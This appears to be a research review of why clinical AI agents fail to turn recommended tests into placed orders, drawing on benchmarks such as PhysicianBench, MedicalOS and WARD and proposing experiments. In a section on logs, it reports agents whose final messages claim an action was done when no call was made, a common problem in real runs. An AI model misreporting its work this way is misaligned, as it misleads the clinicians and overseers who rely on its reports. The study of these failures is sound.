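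If clinical agents behave the same way, writing "she needs a lipase test" should make an order more likely, which makes output gaps harder to explain. It may matter that the model in the maze always has to make a move next, whereas a clinical agent can stop after writing the sentence.

PhysicianBench also shows that reasoning first doesn't prevent every missing order. Liu and colleagues set reasoning effort to high for every model that offered the setting, and output gaps still dominated the action failures of the two models they examined. Reasoning may well have prevented some missing orders.

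### Too few tool calls

Agents may fail to order tests because they make too few tool calls of every kind. In *MedCTA*, Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 107 tasks that involve medical images, such as CT scans and pathology slides. The agents had five tools, including ones that describe an image or read the text in it. Each task had a reference solution checked by clinicians, which used about three tool steps on average. In 99.2% of 1,926 runs, the agent made fewer calls than the reference.

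In one task, the agent had to identify the methods used to detect cancer in sentinel nodes, the lymph nodes that cancer usually spreads to first. The answer was in the labels of a figure. GPT-5.4 didn't follow the reference steps for extracting and using those labels. It answered early and named a generic method instead of the specific ones shown in the figure.

The 99.2% may include runs cut short by technical errors. Errors in the interface or the required format occurred in 64.2% of runs, and a run that breaks down early will contain too few calls whatever the model would have done next. Malformed calls are a separate way to lose an order. But even if every run with an interface or format error also had too few calls, the agent made too few calls without any such error in at least 35% of all runs.

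Scores also rose when Ashraf and colleagues told the agent which tool to use at each step, from 31.3% to 66.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 31.5% to 49.5% for GPT-5.4. They conclude that the models have clinical ability but can't reliably use it when the models must run the process themselves.

GPT-5.4 scored 60.7% when it answered directly from the images without tools, which was better than it did with tools, even when the researchers picked the tools for it. A model that can see the image may not need a tool that describes it, so skipping some of the tool calls may not have hurt its accuracy. Skipping a test order is different, because the model can't get the 58-year-old's lipase value from the record if nobody has measured it.

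PhysicianBench offers little evidence that output gaps occur because agents generally make too few calls. Claude Opus 4.7 made the fewest calls of the 12 models, at 16 per task, and had the smallest share of action failures. GPT-5.4 made about 40 per task and had the largest share. If too few calls caused the gaps, the opposite pattern would be likely, though shares are weak evidence for the reasons above.

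The total number of calls is also a poor guide to how many orders an agent placed, because many of the calls can be searches. The agent in the adrenal case made dozens of searches but never made the one call that would have placed the referral.

### Leaving the order to a doctor

A missing order may instead reflect a misunderstanding about who should place it. If the model treats its note as advice to a doctor, then writing "check lipase" completes its task, and placing the order is the doctor's job. This deference would be sensible in a system where a doctor reads the note and acts on it.

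The instructions in PhysicianBench are ambiguous about whether agents should place orders themselves. The general prompt tells agents to use the create tools to "place orders" and to finish everything in the task before they stop. But it also introduces the model as an assistant "designed to support healthcare professionals", while the adrenal task tells it that it is an endocrinologist. As Liu and colleagues print it, that task asks for a management plan covering laboratory tests and referrals, saved to a file. It doesn't separately ask the agent to order the tests or place the referrals, so an agent could reasonably take the file to be the whole assignment.

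The agent's closing summary has the same ambiguity. It lists "confirmatory labs", including ACTH, as a step in the plan next to the medication changes, but doesn't specify whether the agent or a doctor should order the labs.

The source of the tasks may add to the problem. The original cases were electronic consultations, in which a specialist recommends tests and treatment for the primary-care doctor to act on, so a recommendation without an order was often the correct output. Liu and colleagues rewrote the cases to cover a wider range of roles and settings. But language models have presumably learned from many medical texts in which one doctor advises another, and they may only give advice even when the task expects an order. This is speculation, and nobody has tested it on PhysicianBench.

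The closest evidence comes from cancer care. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave nine models 2,005 written treatment decisions, most of them from US cancer guidelines. In 3.1% to 9.1% of the decisions, depending on the model, the model's reasoning included the correct next step but its final answer wasn't correct. The researchers call this the knowledge-to-action gap.

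It was largest in cautious models that tended to ask for more information: 9.1% for Qwen3.6-Plus, 8.4% for GLM-5 and 8.3% for MiniMax M2.7. One common trigger was a choice between several acceptable treatments. For instance, the guidelines allow two chemotherapy combinations after surgery for stage III colon cancer, and the better one depends on the patient. In such cases, a model would list the correct option but ask for more information instead of choosing it. Another trigger was a decision that depended on several tumour markers. The model would identify the marker that mattered but present several treatments side by side.

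The measure probably overstates how often the models identified the correct step. Their reasoning only had to mention it, so a model that listed three treatments could get credit without singling out the right one. The models also gave all their answers in writing and had no tools for placing orders. The study therefore shows that models sometimes fail to commit to a decision, a failure that comes before any output gap.

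Asking for more information can be a way of requesting a test. In one type of question, a patient has advanced bowel cancer and the record lacks the genetic markers that determine which drugs will work. The correct answer is to ask for those markers before choosing a drug, which in a hospital means ordering a molecular test. A cautious model might therefore request more tests than a decisive one, without necessarily ordering them.

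Caution was often right, too. Zhang and colleagues found that about 84% of the guideline questions called for more information before anyone acted. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most decisive models, committed to treatment too early or without enough information in about 21% of the guideline questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. Pushing a model to act on everything it writes could therefore produce orders that it would have been right to withhold.

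If this kind of caution were the main cause of output gaps, the cautious models should have more trouble with actions on PhysicianBench. The published shares don't show this. Actions made up 19.3% of failures for Qwen3.6-Plus, which had the largest knowledge-to-action gap in the cancer study, and 19.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the smallest. But similar shares could hide a real difference in rates. They also aren't evidence for or against the simpler form of deference, in which a model is confident that the patient needs the test and expects a doctor to order it.

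### An experiment that could separate the causes

The easiest approach would be to stop an agent just before it finishes and ask why it hasn't ordered the lipase test. It might answer that the doctor should do it, or that it has already placed the order. The second answer would be useful because software can check it against the record, but the first is harder to trust. In Okcu and colleagues' maze, the model's preferred move usually settled before it stated a choice in its reasoning, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). A model's explanation after the fact may have little to do with what determined its action.

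Researchers could learn more by running the same agent on several copies of each patient record, with different instructions for each copy, and measuring how often it orders the tests it recommends.

To test for deference to doctors, researchers could tell one group of agents that they are responsible for placing every order and that no doctor will act on the note. A second group would read an equally long passage saying that a doctor will place the orders. Both passages mention orders, so the reminder alone couldn't explain a difference between the groups. If deference is the main cause, the first group should have far fewer missing orders. If the model has trouble turning decisions into tool calls, the wording should matter much less.

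The researchers could also give the agent a tool that creates proposals, the FHIR entries that suggest a test without authorizing it. An agent that leaves the final decision to a doctor might propose a lipase test that it would not order. An agent that makes too few tool calls would probably skip the proposal too, since creating one takes as much work as placing an order.

To test whether agents tend to finish after a certain amount of tool use, researchers could put all the relevant patient data in the prompt, so that the agent has nothing to search for. If the explanation is right, agents should then place more of the orders they recommend. However, removing the searches also shortens the history the model has to track, which could itself explain an increase. A control group could receive the same data through searches that the software runs automatically, which would keep the history long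 without requiring calls from the agent.

If the remaining explanation, the knowing-doing gap, is correct, an extra round of reasoning right after the agent writes its plan should help, as it seemed to for Qwen. This test also needs a control, because any extra turn gives the agent another chance to order something. The control group could get an extra turn of the same length in which the model reasons about another part of the case, such as the wording of the note.

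These causes could all operate at once, and they could differ between models, so it would be worth combining the changes and testing several models. A model that improves only when it is told that ordering is its job needs a different fix from one that improves only when it reasons again.

The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Suppose agents fail to order 10% of the tests they request, and a change in the instructions halves that to 5%. By the standard formula, detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 430 requested tests in each group. If the true shortfall is 3%, as the most likely reading of the MedicalOS counts suggests, detecting a fall to 1.5% takes about 1,500. Both numbers would be higher in practice because requests for the same patient aren't independent. If agents requested two tests per task, one run through PhysicianBench's 100 tasks would yield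 200 requests. Three runs would yield 600, perhaps enough to detect the larger effect but far too few for the smaller one.

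## Orders that are attempted and not accepted

An agent can also try to order a test and fail. It may call a tool that doesn't exist, leave out a field or give a priority that the server doesn't recognise. The test then goes unordered, just as if the agent had written its note and stopped. But a failed attempt often produces an error message, which the agent can use to correct the order.

### Orders written as text

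Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, counted such errors in an earlier generation of models. They built a simulated emergency department from the records of 2,400 patients at a Boston hospital. The patients all had abdominal pain caused by appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). Privacy rules barred the researchers from sending the records to outside companies, so they used models they could download, all based on Meta's Llama 2. Of these, Llama 2 Chat, OASST and WizardLM could manage the full work-up.

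To request a test, a model had to write a line that began with "Action:" and named one of three tools (Physical Examination, Laboratory Tests or Imaging), followed by a line specifying the test. Models made formatting errors, such as writing "Order labs" instead of "Action: Laboratory Tests", once every two to four patients. They also invented a tool, such as "Consult specialist", once every two to five patients.

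Hager and colleagues recorded the badly formatted requests but answered them anyway, so these errors had little effect on the models' results. A hospital's ordering system would accept fewer such requests. When a model invented a tool, the study's software rejected the request and listed the valid tools.

The supplement to *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* includes an example with synthetic patient data in which WizardLM requested an ultrasound. The software replied that ultrasound was unavailable and suggested another kind of imaging. The model switched to a CT scan, which showed appendicitis, and then called a "Surgery" tool that didn't exist. After the rejection, it listed the operation as a recommended treatment and finished. That was acceptable here because the task asked for written treatment advice. If the model handled a rejected lipase order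 the same way, the test would appear in the note as a recommendation.

None of the three models consistently ordered every category of laboratory test that the guidelines required. OASST did best, but it ordered a pancreatic enzyme test (lipase or amylase) for only 56.5% of the patients with pancreatitis. Formatting can't explain much of this, since the software answered badly formatted requests. Hager and colleagues attribute the omissions to a tendency to diagnose too early. They don't report how often a model mentioned lipase in its reasoning and then failed to request it, so the models may have intended to order some of the missing tests and wrongly decided against others or overlooked them. The models also had to think of the tests themselves. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that OASST's prompt didn't list the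 available ones.

### What function calling changed

Most newer agents request tests by calling tools, a method known as function calling. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of its fields. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which expands Hager and colleagues' benchmark to 10,000 cases and 19 conditions, uses this method. In *KlinikeBench*, an imaging order has fields for the scan type and body part, and the software rejects calls to any tool that the task doesn't offer.

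Function calling also changes how software handles a sentence like "Order labs". Hager and colleagues' software could treat it as a badly formatted request and return the results. In a harness like the one Liu and colleagues built, the same sentence is ordinary text and triggers no error, so it no longer counts as an attempted order.

Format errors haven't disappeared either, as Ashraf and colleagues' tests with medical images showed.

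A correctly formatted order can still have the wrong contents. *CAREAgent* (Hou, Huai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model with 7 billion parameters to write complete clinical orders, and compared them with reference orders extracted from two sets of patient cases, MedChain and ClinicalBench. The table shows how often the model got three fields right in non-medication orders, which include tests, operations and nursing care.

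| Field | MedChain | ClinicalBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order name | 59.5% | 39.3% |
| Order type | 24.2% | 18.5% |
| Priority | 17.6% | 5.7% |

These figures measure agreement with the reference orders, and Hou and colleagues didn't submit the orders to an ordering system. The low score for type is odd, because anyone who knows that an order is for serum lipase also knows that it's a laboratory test. This may be partly because a language model judged whether names matched in meaning, while type and priority had to match exactly.

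The priority scores are also hard to interpret. There were six levels, and a doctor might reasonably have chosen the one above or below the reference level. For most orders, the reference level was based on urgency and other factors that another language model had scored. Still, the results suggest that a model can often name the right test but get other details of the order wrong.

### Where an order can fail

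An order for the 58-year-old's lipase test could fail at seven points.

| Point of failure | Example | What the agent sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool name | The agent calls `order_lipase`, which doesn't exist | A rejection, perhaps with a list of valid tools |
| Required fields | The call has no patient identifier | An error, which may or may not name the missing field |
| Test code | The order says "Lipase" but carries 1798-8, the code for amylase | Usually a success message |
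| Priority | The agent writes "high", but FHIR allows only routine, urgent, asap and stat | An error for "high", but a success message for "routine", even if the test is urgent |
| Availability | The laboratory doesn't offer the test | "Not available", or the result of a different test |
| Acknowledgement | The server saves the order, but its reply never arrives | A timeout, which looks the same as if the server had saved nothing |
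| Return of the result | The agent searches for the result with the wrong code | An empty list, as if the laboratory hadn't finished |

The agent's next step should depend on why the order failed. *Bench2Robust* (2026) points out that some tool failures go away on a retry, some persist, and some give no sign that anything went wrong.

Agents usually retry when they see an error. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 non-medical tasks that could still be solved despite deliberately unreliable tools. After the first failed call, the models tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and stopped in fewer than 12%. Some models switched to another tool more often than others.

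In 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent kept making calls without recovering, and in another 26.7% it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. Models solved only 13% to 35% of the tasks with the hardest faults, in which the agent chose the right tool but its arguments were lost, renamed or rejected on the way. A missing patient identifier could cause a similar problem, because repeating the same call would produce the same error.

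A good explanation of the error helped far more than extra attempts. Tian and colleagues tested five models on 200 of the tasks and let them retry the ones they failed. Telling a model what was wrong with the tools raised its score by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten more rounds without an explanation raised it by 3.5 to 11.5 points.

*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the same effect in a simulated FHIR record. On tasks they could solve without tool faults, the small open models tested failed in 32% to 68% of runs with faults. In one experiment, the researchers added software that checked the agent's calls but replaced detailed errors about search fields with a generic message. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, then repeated invalid requests and never created the required entries. Its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732 runs with faults,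 and from 125 to 69 out of 138 runs without them.

Zhan and colleagues identified the generic message as a likely cause only afterwards, from the logs, and didn't test a version that kept the detailed errors. The same software raised another model's successes in the runs with faults from 519 to 726; that model was gpt-oss-20b.

An order with the wrong test code, or with a valid priority that is too low, usually produces no error, so the agent has no reason to stop. The 58-year-old might get an amylase result instead of a lipase result, or get the lipase result hours late, while the agent treats the order as complete.

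When a test is unavailable, the agent may substitute another, as WizardLM did with the CT scan. (In MedicalOS, the software made the substitution rather than the agent.) Amylase might be a reasonable replacement for lipase, but a liver panel would be used to investigate a different problem. If the agent gives up instead, a doctor needs to know that the test wasn't done.

Timeouts are harder, because the agent can't tell from the message whether the server saved the order, and so whether to try again. Zhan and colleagues simulated both cases for orders and other new entries. With a policy of retrying, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode created duplicates in 51 of the 60 cases where the server had already saved the entry. Without that policy, it created five. But if the server hasn't saved the order, an agent that doesn't retry leaves it missing.

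The agent, or software acting for it, can search the record before retrying an order. This works only if new entries appear promptly in the search. When Zhan and colleagues temporarily hid a saved entry from the search, their checking software failed in all 60 cases with each of four models.

An agent can also miss existing results when it searches for them. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), a search with one malformed field can return an empty list with no error. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) reports that agents often search for laboratory results by readable name instead of standard code, and so miss some of them. An agent that misses the lipase result might order the test again or finish the work-up without it.

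### An acknowledged order without a result

Sometimes the server accepts an order but never returns a result. In *KlinikeBench*, agents interview a simulated patient, use clinical tools and record a diagnosis, normally within 32 turns. The general tools for ordering laboratory tests and scans store the order and assign it an identifier but don't generate a measurement. If the agent asks for the result, it may receive "not_available" or a placeholder marked as mocked. Some specialised studies, such as recordings of a muscle's electrical activity, return prepared findings, but the benchmark has only 130 of these across its 333 tasks.

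An agent can therefore place an order correctly and get no information from it. In a hospital, this could happen if the laboratory lost the blood sample.

The benchmark gives credit for calling each required tool, whether or not the response is useful. Even so, the best model on this measure, Gemini 3.8 Flash, called all the required tools in only 53.8% of tasks. The average across 31 models was 27.9%, although they diagnosed 73.6% of patients correctly.

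A typical task requires five tools, some of which look up information or make referrals, and an agent that misses any of them gets no credit. Faulty tools probably don't explain the low scores, because the benchmark's developers tried all 3,550 combinations of task and tool with typical inputs and none crashed. But the score alone can't show whether an agent never called a tool, ran out of turns or made a call that the software rejected.

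### Telling a rejected call from one never made

A log can show whether an order was rejected or never attempted if it keeps every call and reply, as Liu and colleagues' harness does. The encounter transcript in *KlinikeBench* keeps only accepted calls, so the two cases look the same there.

Suppose the 58-year-old's agent writes that she needs four tests now. After the run, an investigator compares the log with her record:

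| Requested test | Call in the log | Reply | Order in the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liver panel | Yes | 201 Created | Yes |
| Lipase | Yes, with priority "high" | Error: invalid priority | No |
| Calcium | Yes | Timeout | Yes |
| Ultrasound | No | None | No |

The lipase and ultrasound orders are missing from the record, but only the log shows that the agent tried to order lipase. Someone who read only the log would think the calcium order had failed, and resending it would create a duplicate.

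The lipase order needs a technical fix, such as an error message that lists the valid priorities or a schema that allows only those four values. Reminding the agent to order lipase might make it repeat the invalid call. A reminder or clearer instructions about who places orders might help with the ultrasound. Better error messages would not help there, because the agent never made a call to order it.

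An agent's log is better evidence of what it did than its final message. For *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct runs from MedAgentBench and introduced one error into each copy. In 60 copies, she deleted a required call but left the final message reporting the action as done. Language models that saw only the task and the final message couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones. A rule-based program that compared the agent's claims with its calls caught all 60. Claiming an action without making the call was also among the most common problems that the program found in 1,260 unaltered runs.

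The same program caught none of 60 copies in which Ghafouri had replaced a code with a valid one for a different test, drug or referral. Language models that could read the full log caught 95% of these on average. An order with the wrong code looks successful in a log because it has a call, an acceptance and an entry in the record. The harness could catch the error automatically by looking up the code before sending the order and checking that it matches the test the agent named.

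## Why longer work-ups lose more orders

Zhu and Wu noticed that the gap in MedicalOS became more apparent as patients needed more examinations. This could simply be because more tests mean more chances to miss one. But the risk of missing each test might also rise, so that an agent is less likely to order the fifth test than the first. This is plausible, and experiments outside medicine have found something similar, but none of the studies below measured it for test orders.

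### The same risk, repeated

Suppose an agent places the order for each test it requests with probability p, and that one order has no influence on the next. For a patient with n requested tests:

```
average number of missing orders  =  n * (1 - p)
chance that no order is missing   =  p^n
```

| Requested tests | Missing orders on average, p = 0.97 | No order missing, p = 0.97 | No order missing, p = 0.95 |
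| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03 | 97% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 91% | 86% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 86% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 74% | 60% |
| 27 | 0.81 | 44% | 25% |

A value of 0.97 matches the most likely reading of the MedicalOS counts. At that constant rate, patients with three or more examinations would account for about two-thirds of the missing orders because they had two-thirds of the examinations. The gap would widen in longer runs even though the risk per test stayed the same.

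Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task can get before the chance of a flawless run drops to some level s:

```
longest task  =  ln(s) / ln(p)
```

When s is one half, an agent that places 97% of its orders can handle about 23 tests, and one that places 99% can handle about 69. Cutting the loss per test from 3% to 1% triples the length of the work-up the agent can handle. Small improvements in reliability matter much more for patients who need many tests than for those who need one.

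The formula assumes that the risk is constant, that failures are independent and that the agent never corrects a mistake. But an agent can still place a missing order while it is running. If it reread its note before finishing and caught half of its omissions, p would rise from 0.97 to 0.985, and the chance of placing all five orders would rise from 86% to 93%.

The last row of the table needs care because the 27 is the average number of tool calls in a PhysicianBench task, and many of those calls are searches, which an agent can often skip or repeat without harm. GPT-5.5 made about 42 calls per task and completed the most tasks, which we would not expect if every call carried its own risk of ruining the task. In a close comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 made markedly more calls on the tasks where it did better, which suggests that the extra searching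 helped.

### Failures that cluster

PhysicianBench (Liu et al.) ran every task three times, which also lets us test the assumptions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 46.3% of runs. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent, it would succeed in all three runs on about 10% of tasks (0.463³), but it did so on 28%.

GPT-5.5's reported chance of at least one success in three runs is 57.4%, but the same assumptions predict about 85%. With 100 tasks and three runs of each, a direct count would give a whole-number percentage, so the 57.4% must be an estimate. Averaging 1 − (1 − c/3)³ over all tasks, where c is the number of successes on a task, reproduces the published figure for all 12 models. Together with the other two figures, this formula implies the following split for GPT-5.5.

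| Successes in three runs | Tasks expected with equal difficulty and independent runs | Tasks implied by the published figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10 | 28 |
| 2 | 35 | 21 |
| 1 | 40 | 13 |
| 0 | 15 | 38 |

GPT-5.5 got the same result in all three runs on 66 tasks. If its failures fell at random across tasks, we would expect only 25, so they cluster in certain tasks. Chance still plays a part, since on 34 tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

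These are successes on whole tasks, and most failed checkpoints don't involve orders. Still, if tasks differ this much in difficulty, missing orders probably cluster in certain patients too. If 100 patients have five requested tests each, an agent that misses 3% of the orders misses 15 of 500. About 14 patients will be missing at least one order if the misses are independent, but all 15 misses could belong to three patients if the agent misses every order for a few difficult ones.

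The average number of missing orders is n(1 − p) whether or not failures are independent. The chance of a complete set does depend on independence, and p^n usually underestimates it when failures cluster. Clustering also changes who is at risk, because an agent that occasionally misses one test of five does a little harm to many patients, while one that places no orders for three patients may seriously harm each of them.

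### Long histories and earlier mistakes

The risk per test can rise during a work-up only if something changes between the first test and the fifth. One change is that the harness sends the model a longer history, which may include the model's own earlier mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues studied both effects by giving models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any decline in performance had to come from carrying out the steps.

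Nearly all of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have had no mistakes after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which a constant risk of error can't explain.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers. When they made all of those answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so a long history lowers accuracy even without errors. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A language model learns to produce likely continuations of text, and a history full of errors makes another error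 a likely continuation.

Something similar could happen in a medical record. Suppose an agent has written "liver panel and calcium requested" and ordered neither. Its history now contains an example of writing that tests were requested without ordering them, and it may do the same with the ultrasound. This is speculation, because adding numbers is very different from ordering tests.

Self-conditioning may also matter less for current agents. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models were no better protected against it, but models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected by earlier mistakes. These models could also carry out far longer plans. GPT-5, released in 2025, completed more than 2,100 steps of the adding task in a single reply, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. Placing five orders from a finished list is a much shorter task. If strong agents do lose more orders late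 in a work-up, the cause is probably something the adding task leaves out, such as remembering which tests are still outstanding.

### Losing track of pending tests

The model's history includes every test it has recommended, but a simple harness doesn't mark which of them still need to be ordered. To find a missing order, the model has to compare the tests it recommended with the calls it made. This is harder with ten tests than with one, particularly if the recommendations are spread over 40 tool calls with long laboratory reports in between.

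Ding and colleagues' benchmark, WARD, is the closest thing to a direct study of this problem. It follows 40 patients through 95 hospital stays, most of them for cancer. The researchers stopped each patient's history at four to ten decision points, or checkpoints, for a total of 240. At each one, the model receives everything known by then. It has to pick out the relevant evidence, describe the patient's state, propose the next actions and decide whether to investigate further, treat, wait for a result or discharge the patient. A panel of 20 physicians reviewed the reference answers.

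At 31 checkpoints, the right decision was to wait for a pending result. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models tested, chose to wait at only nine of them (29%), although it was right 90% of the time when the patient needed more investigation. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 74%, and the median across 12 models was about 42%. Some of the wrong answers, such as continuing to investigate while the result was pending, may have been fairly harmless.

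Others were not. In one case, Qwen3-14B judged that a patient could move on to discharge or follow-up and listed nothing outstanding, although the pathology report on her breast lesion had not arrived. It made the opposite mistake with a 48-year-old woman whose thyroid and lymph nodes doctors were investigating. The model correctly restated the findings of two cell reports in her record, then listed the same reports as awaited and said the investigation should continue because they were missing. Qwen3-14B is a small model and produced a valid answer at only about a third of checkpoints, so stronger models may rarely make such obvious errors.

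GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model at naming what was still holding up a patient's care, but its F1 score was only 22.9%. A score of 100% would mean the model listed everything in the reference answer and nothing else.

### Recognising evidence and acting on it

In WARD, the models' median F1 score was 48.42% for recognising evidence, 17.72% for describing the patient's state, and 11.81% for proposing the next actions. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a gap between recognising evidence and proposing actions.

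The scores aren't directly comparable, though. A model recognises evidence by selecting entries from the record it has just read, and the software compares their identifiers and assigned roles with the reference. It proposes an action by writing a sentence, and the full clinical meaning must match a reference action. For example, "continue chemotherapy after reviewing the blood count" gets no credit if the reference also includes a review of kidney function, liver function and symptoms. Even a model equally good at both tasks would probably score lower on actions.

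For comparison, three physicians completed 50 of the checkpoints from the same information, and the researchers scored their answers the same way.

| | Physicians' average | Models' average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linking evidence to conclusions and actions | 21.6% | 11.9% |
| Patient's state | 28.2% | 14.7% |
| Next actions | 35.0% | 15.8% |

The physicians scored about twice as high as the nine models in this comparison, so the models do fall short. But the physicians' own scores for next actions ranged from 27.4% to 43.2%. An action score of 12% therefore doesn't mean that 88% of what a model proposed was wrong. The published comparison leaves out the physicians' scores for recognising evidence, so we can't tell whether doctors have the same gap between recognising evidence and acting on it.

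Ding and colleagues also found that, after picking out the right evidence, models missed or contradicted a conclusion or critical action that the reference tied to that evidence in 74% to 91% of instances, depending on the model. Most of these instances concern descriptions of the patient rather than actions such as ordering a test, and omitting "diabetes, currently stable" counts as much as omitting a biopsy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate covers 4,166 instances, but the reference answers contain only 823 actions in all, so at least 80% of the instances must have been statements about the patient's condition.

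Another measure tracks whether models keep identifying the same evidence as the record grows. When a model had correctly picked out a piece of evidence at one checkpoint, it failed to do so at the next in a median of 38% of cases, even though the evidence was still relevant. This doesn't show that models forget, because the model answers each checkpoint from scratch and never sees its earlier answers. The result could partly reflect the difficulty of a longer record, since later checkpoints contain more text. It could also reflect inconsistent labelling, because a model that picks the same evidence but assigns it a different role gets no credit.

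### Tests that depend on other tests

In a second part of WARD, the model works through a whole hospital stay, making one tool call per turn. This part is much smaller, with four models and ten patients, nine of whom had breast surgery. The software compares each call with a hidden map of what happened to the real patient. If the call matches a step that is possible at that point, the software moves the case forward and releases any new findings.

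Only 138 of the 1,204 calls (11.46%) moved a case forward. Another 53% were valid but had no recorded result to release, 28% came before a prerequisite was complete, and 8% repeated a finished step or otherwise made no progress. Only one of the 40 runs reached the end, although a scripted sequence could finish every case in 38 calls or fewer. Most runs had a limit of 40 calls, and raising it to 60 produced no additional completions.

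Technical problems explain some of this. Nine of the ten runs with Gemini 3.6 Flash ended because the model kept producing invalid calls, and connection failures cut short four of the ten with Kimi K3. But none of the 20 runs with the two GPT-5.6 models had these problems, and 19 still used up their calls.

Prerequisites could explain why longer work-ups lose orders. In one run, the patient was a 69-year-old woman with a breast mass. GPT-5.6 Sol requested a biopsy on its third call, and the software returned a message that the prerequisites were incomplete, without naming them. The model retrieved her assessment and consent records, tried again, and got the same message. It then obtained an ultrasound, and its next biopsy request succeeded.

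The model kept track of the biopsy throughout, but extra steps like these can cause an agent to lose an order. If the 58-year-old with abdominal pain needs a CT scan with contrast dye, her doctors may first want to check her kidney function. An agent that writes "CT with contrast" and then orders a creatinine test has to come back to order the scan once the result arrives. This may happen several times for a patient who needs eight tests, but not for one who needs a single blood test. Across WARD, the share of blocked steps that a model later completed ranged from 6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Returning to a blocked step would presumably be easier if the hospital system showed which prerequisite was missing.

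The model also stalled on the 69-year-old's case. It completed six of the 12 reference steps in its first nine calls and none in the next 31. At one point it tried to read the report of a cancer operation that had never taken place. This is consistent with agents doing worse as a work-up gets longer, but it is a single run, and the early steps (taking a history, reading the admission notes) may have been easier.

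The first of those 31 calls also shows the weakness of scoring an agent against one path. The biopsy had confirmed an invasive cancer, and the model ordered hormone receptor and HER2 tests on the sample. Doctors routinely use these tests to choose treatment for breast cancer. The record had no result to release at that stage, so the order counted as no progress. The model then placed the same order again, which would be a duplicate in a hospital.

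Ding and colleagues checked five failed runs for this problem and judged 24 of the 168 valid calls that made no progress to be clinically reasonable. They chose those runs because they suspected such a mismatch, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that 11.46% understates how often the agents did something sensible. It also suggests that the scoring isn't the main reason for the low figure, since even in these runs most of the unproductive calls were not judged reasonable.

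WARD doesn't compare the tests an agent says the patient needs with the orders the agent places, so it can't provide an execution rate for long work-ups. It does show that current models have trouble making progress through long cases, and that this trouble often includes leaving prerequisites unfinished.

### More tools and more kinds of action

Two other clinical benchmarks report that agents do worse as their work becomes more complicated, but both mainly change the choices open to the agent rather than the number of tests it has to order.

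*How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulated radiology department, and an updated version of the paper includes newer models. The agent has to call image-analysis tools in the right order, for example to identify the body part, outline an organ, find an abnormality and write a report. The simulated tools always work, so failures come from how the agent uses them.

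Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the whole required sequence without an error in 85.6% of cases when it had 12 to 15 tools to choose from, 76.6% with 27 to 34 tools, and 42.5% with 169. The sequence of tools it used hardly changed, averaging 0.97 edits away from the correct one with the fewest tools and 1.28 with the most, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one tool. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the agent still planned soundly but failed in carrying out its plans, often by passing the wrong output from one tool to the next.

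That is broadly convincing, but the agent also got worse at choosing tools. The share of steps at which it used the right kind of tool fell from 81.5% to 61.7%.

The agent also failed earlier when it had more tools. In failed runs, it had completed an average of 82% of the required steps with the smallest set of tools and 32% with the largest. A large set of tools therefore seems to cause trouble from the start, not just late in a long sequence. This suggests that an agent with hundreds of order types might lose test orders even in a short work-up.

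Another result in the same paper seems more directly related to length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.1% of regular tasks, 50.9% of medium ones and 32.7% of the most difficult, which the abstract describes as long-chain tasks. If these levels correspond to the paper's step groups (fewer than four, four to six, and six or more), a constant risk of failure at each step is enough to explain the decline. A success rate of 69.1% over three steps implies about 88.4% per step. At that rate, an agent would complete 54% of five-step tasks and 33% of nine-step tasks, close to the reported figures. The tasks also differ in kind, since the longer ones include planning a treatment and the short ones include outlining an organ.

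*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used records of real visits to general practitioners and varied the actions available to the agent while keeping the patients the same. In the simplest version, the agent could only diagnose and treat. In the fullest, it could also question the patient, examine them, order tests and refer them to a specialist. When an action was unavailable, the agent started with the information that action would have produced, so in the versions without testing it already had the test results.

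Adding the test action lowered diagnostic accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points across the models, the largest drop from any single action. Adding patient questioning lowered it by 4.1 points. The patients and the available facts stayed the same, so this is good evidence that models diagnose less accurately when they have to obtain test results themselves.

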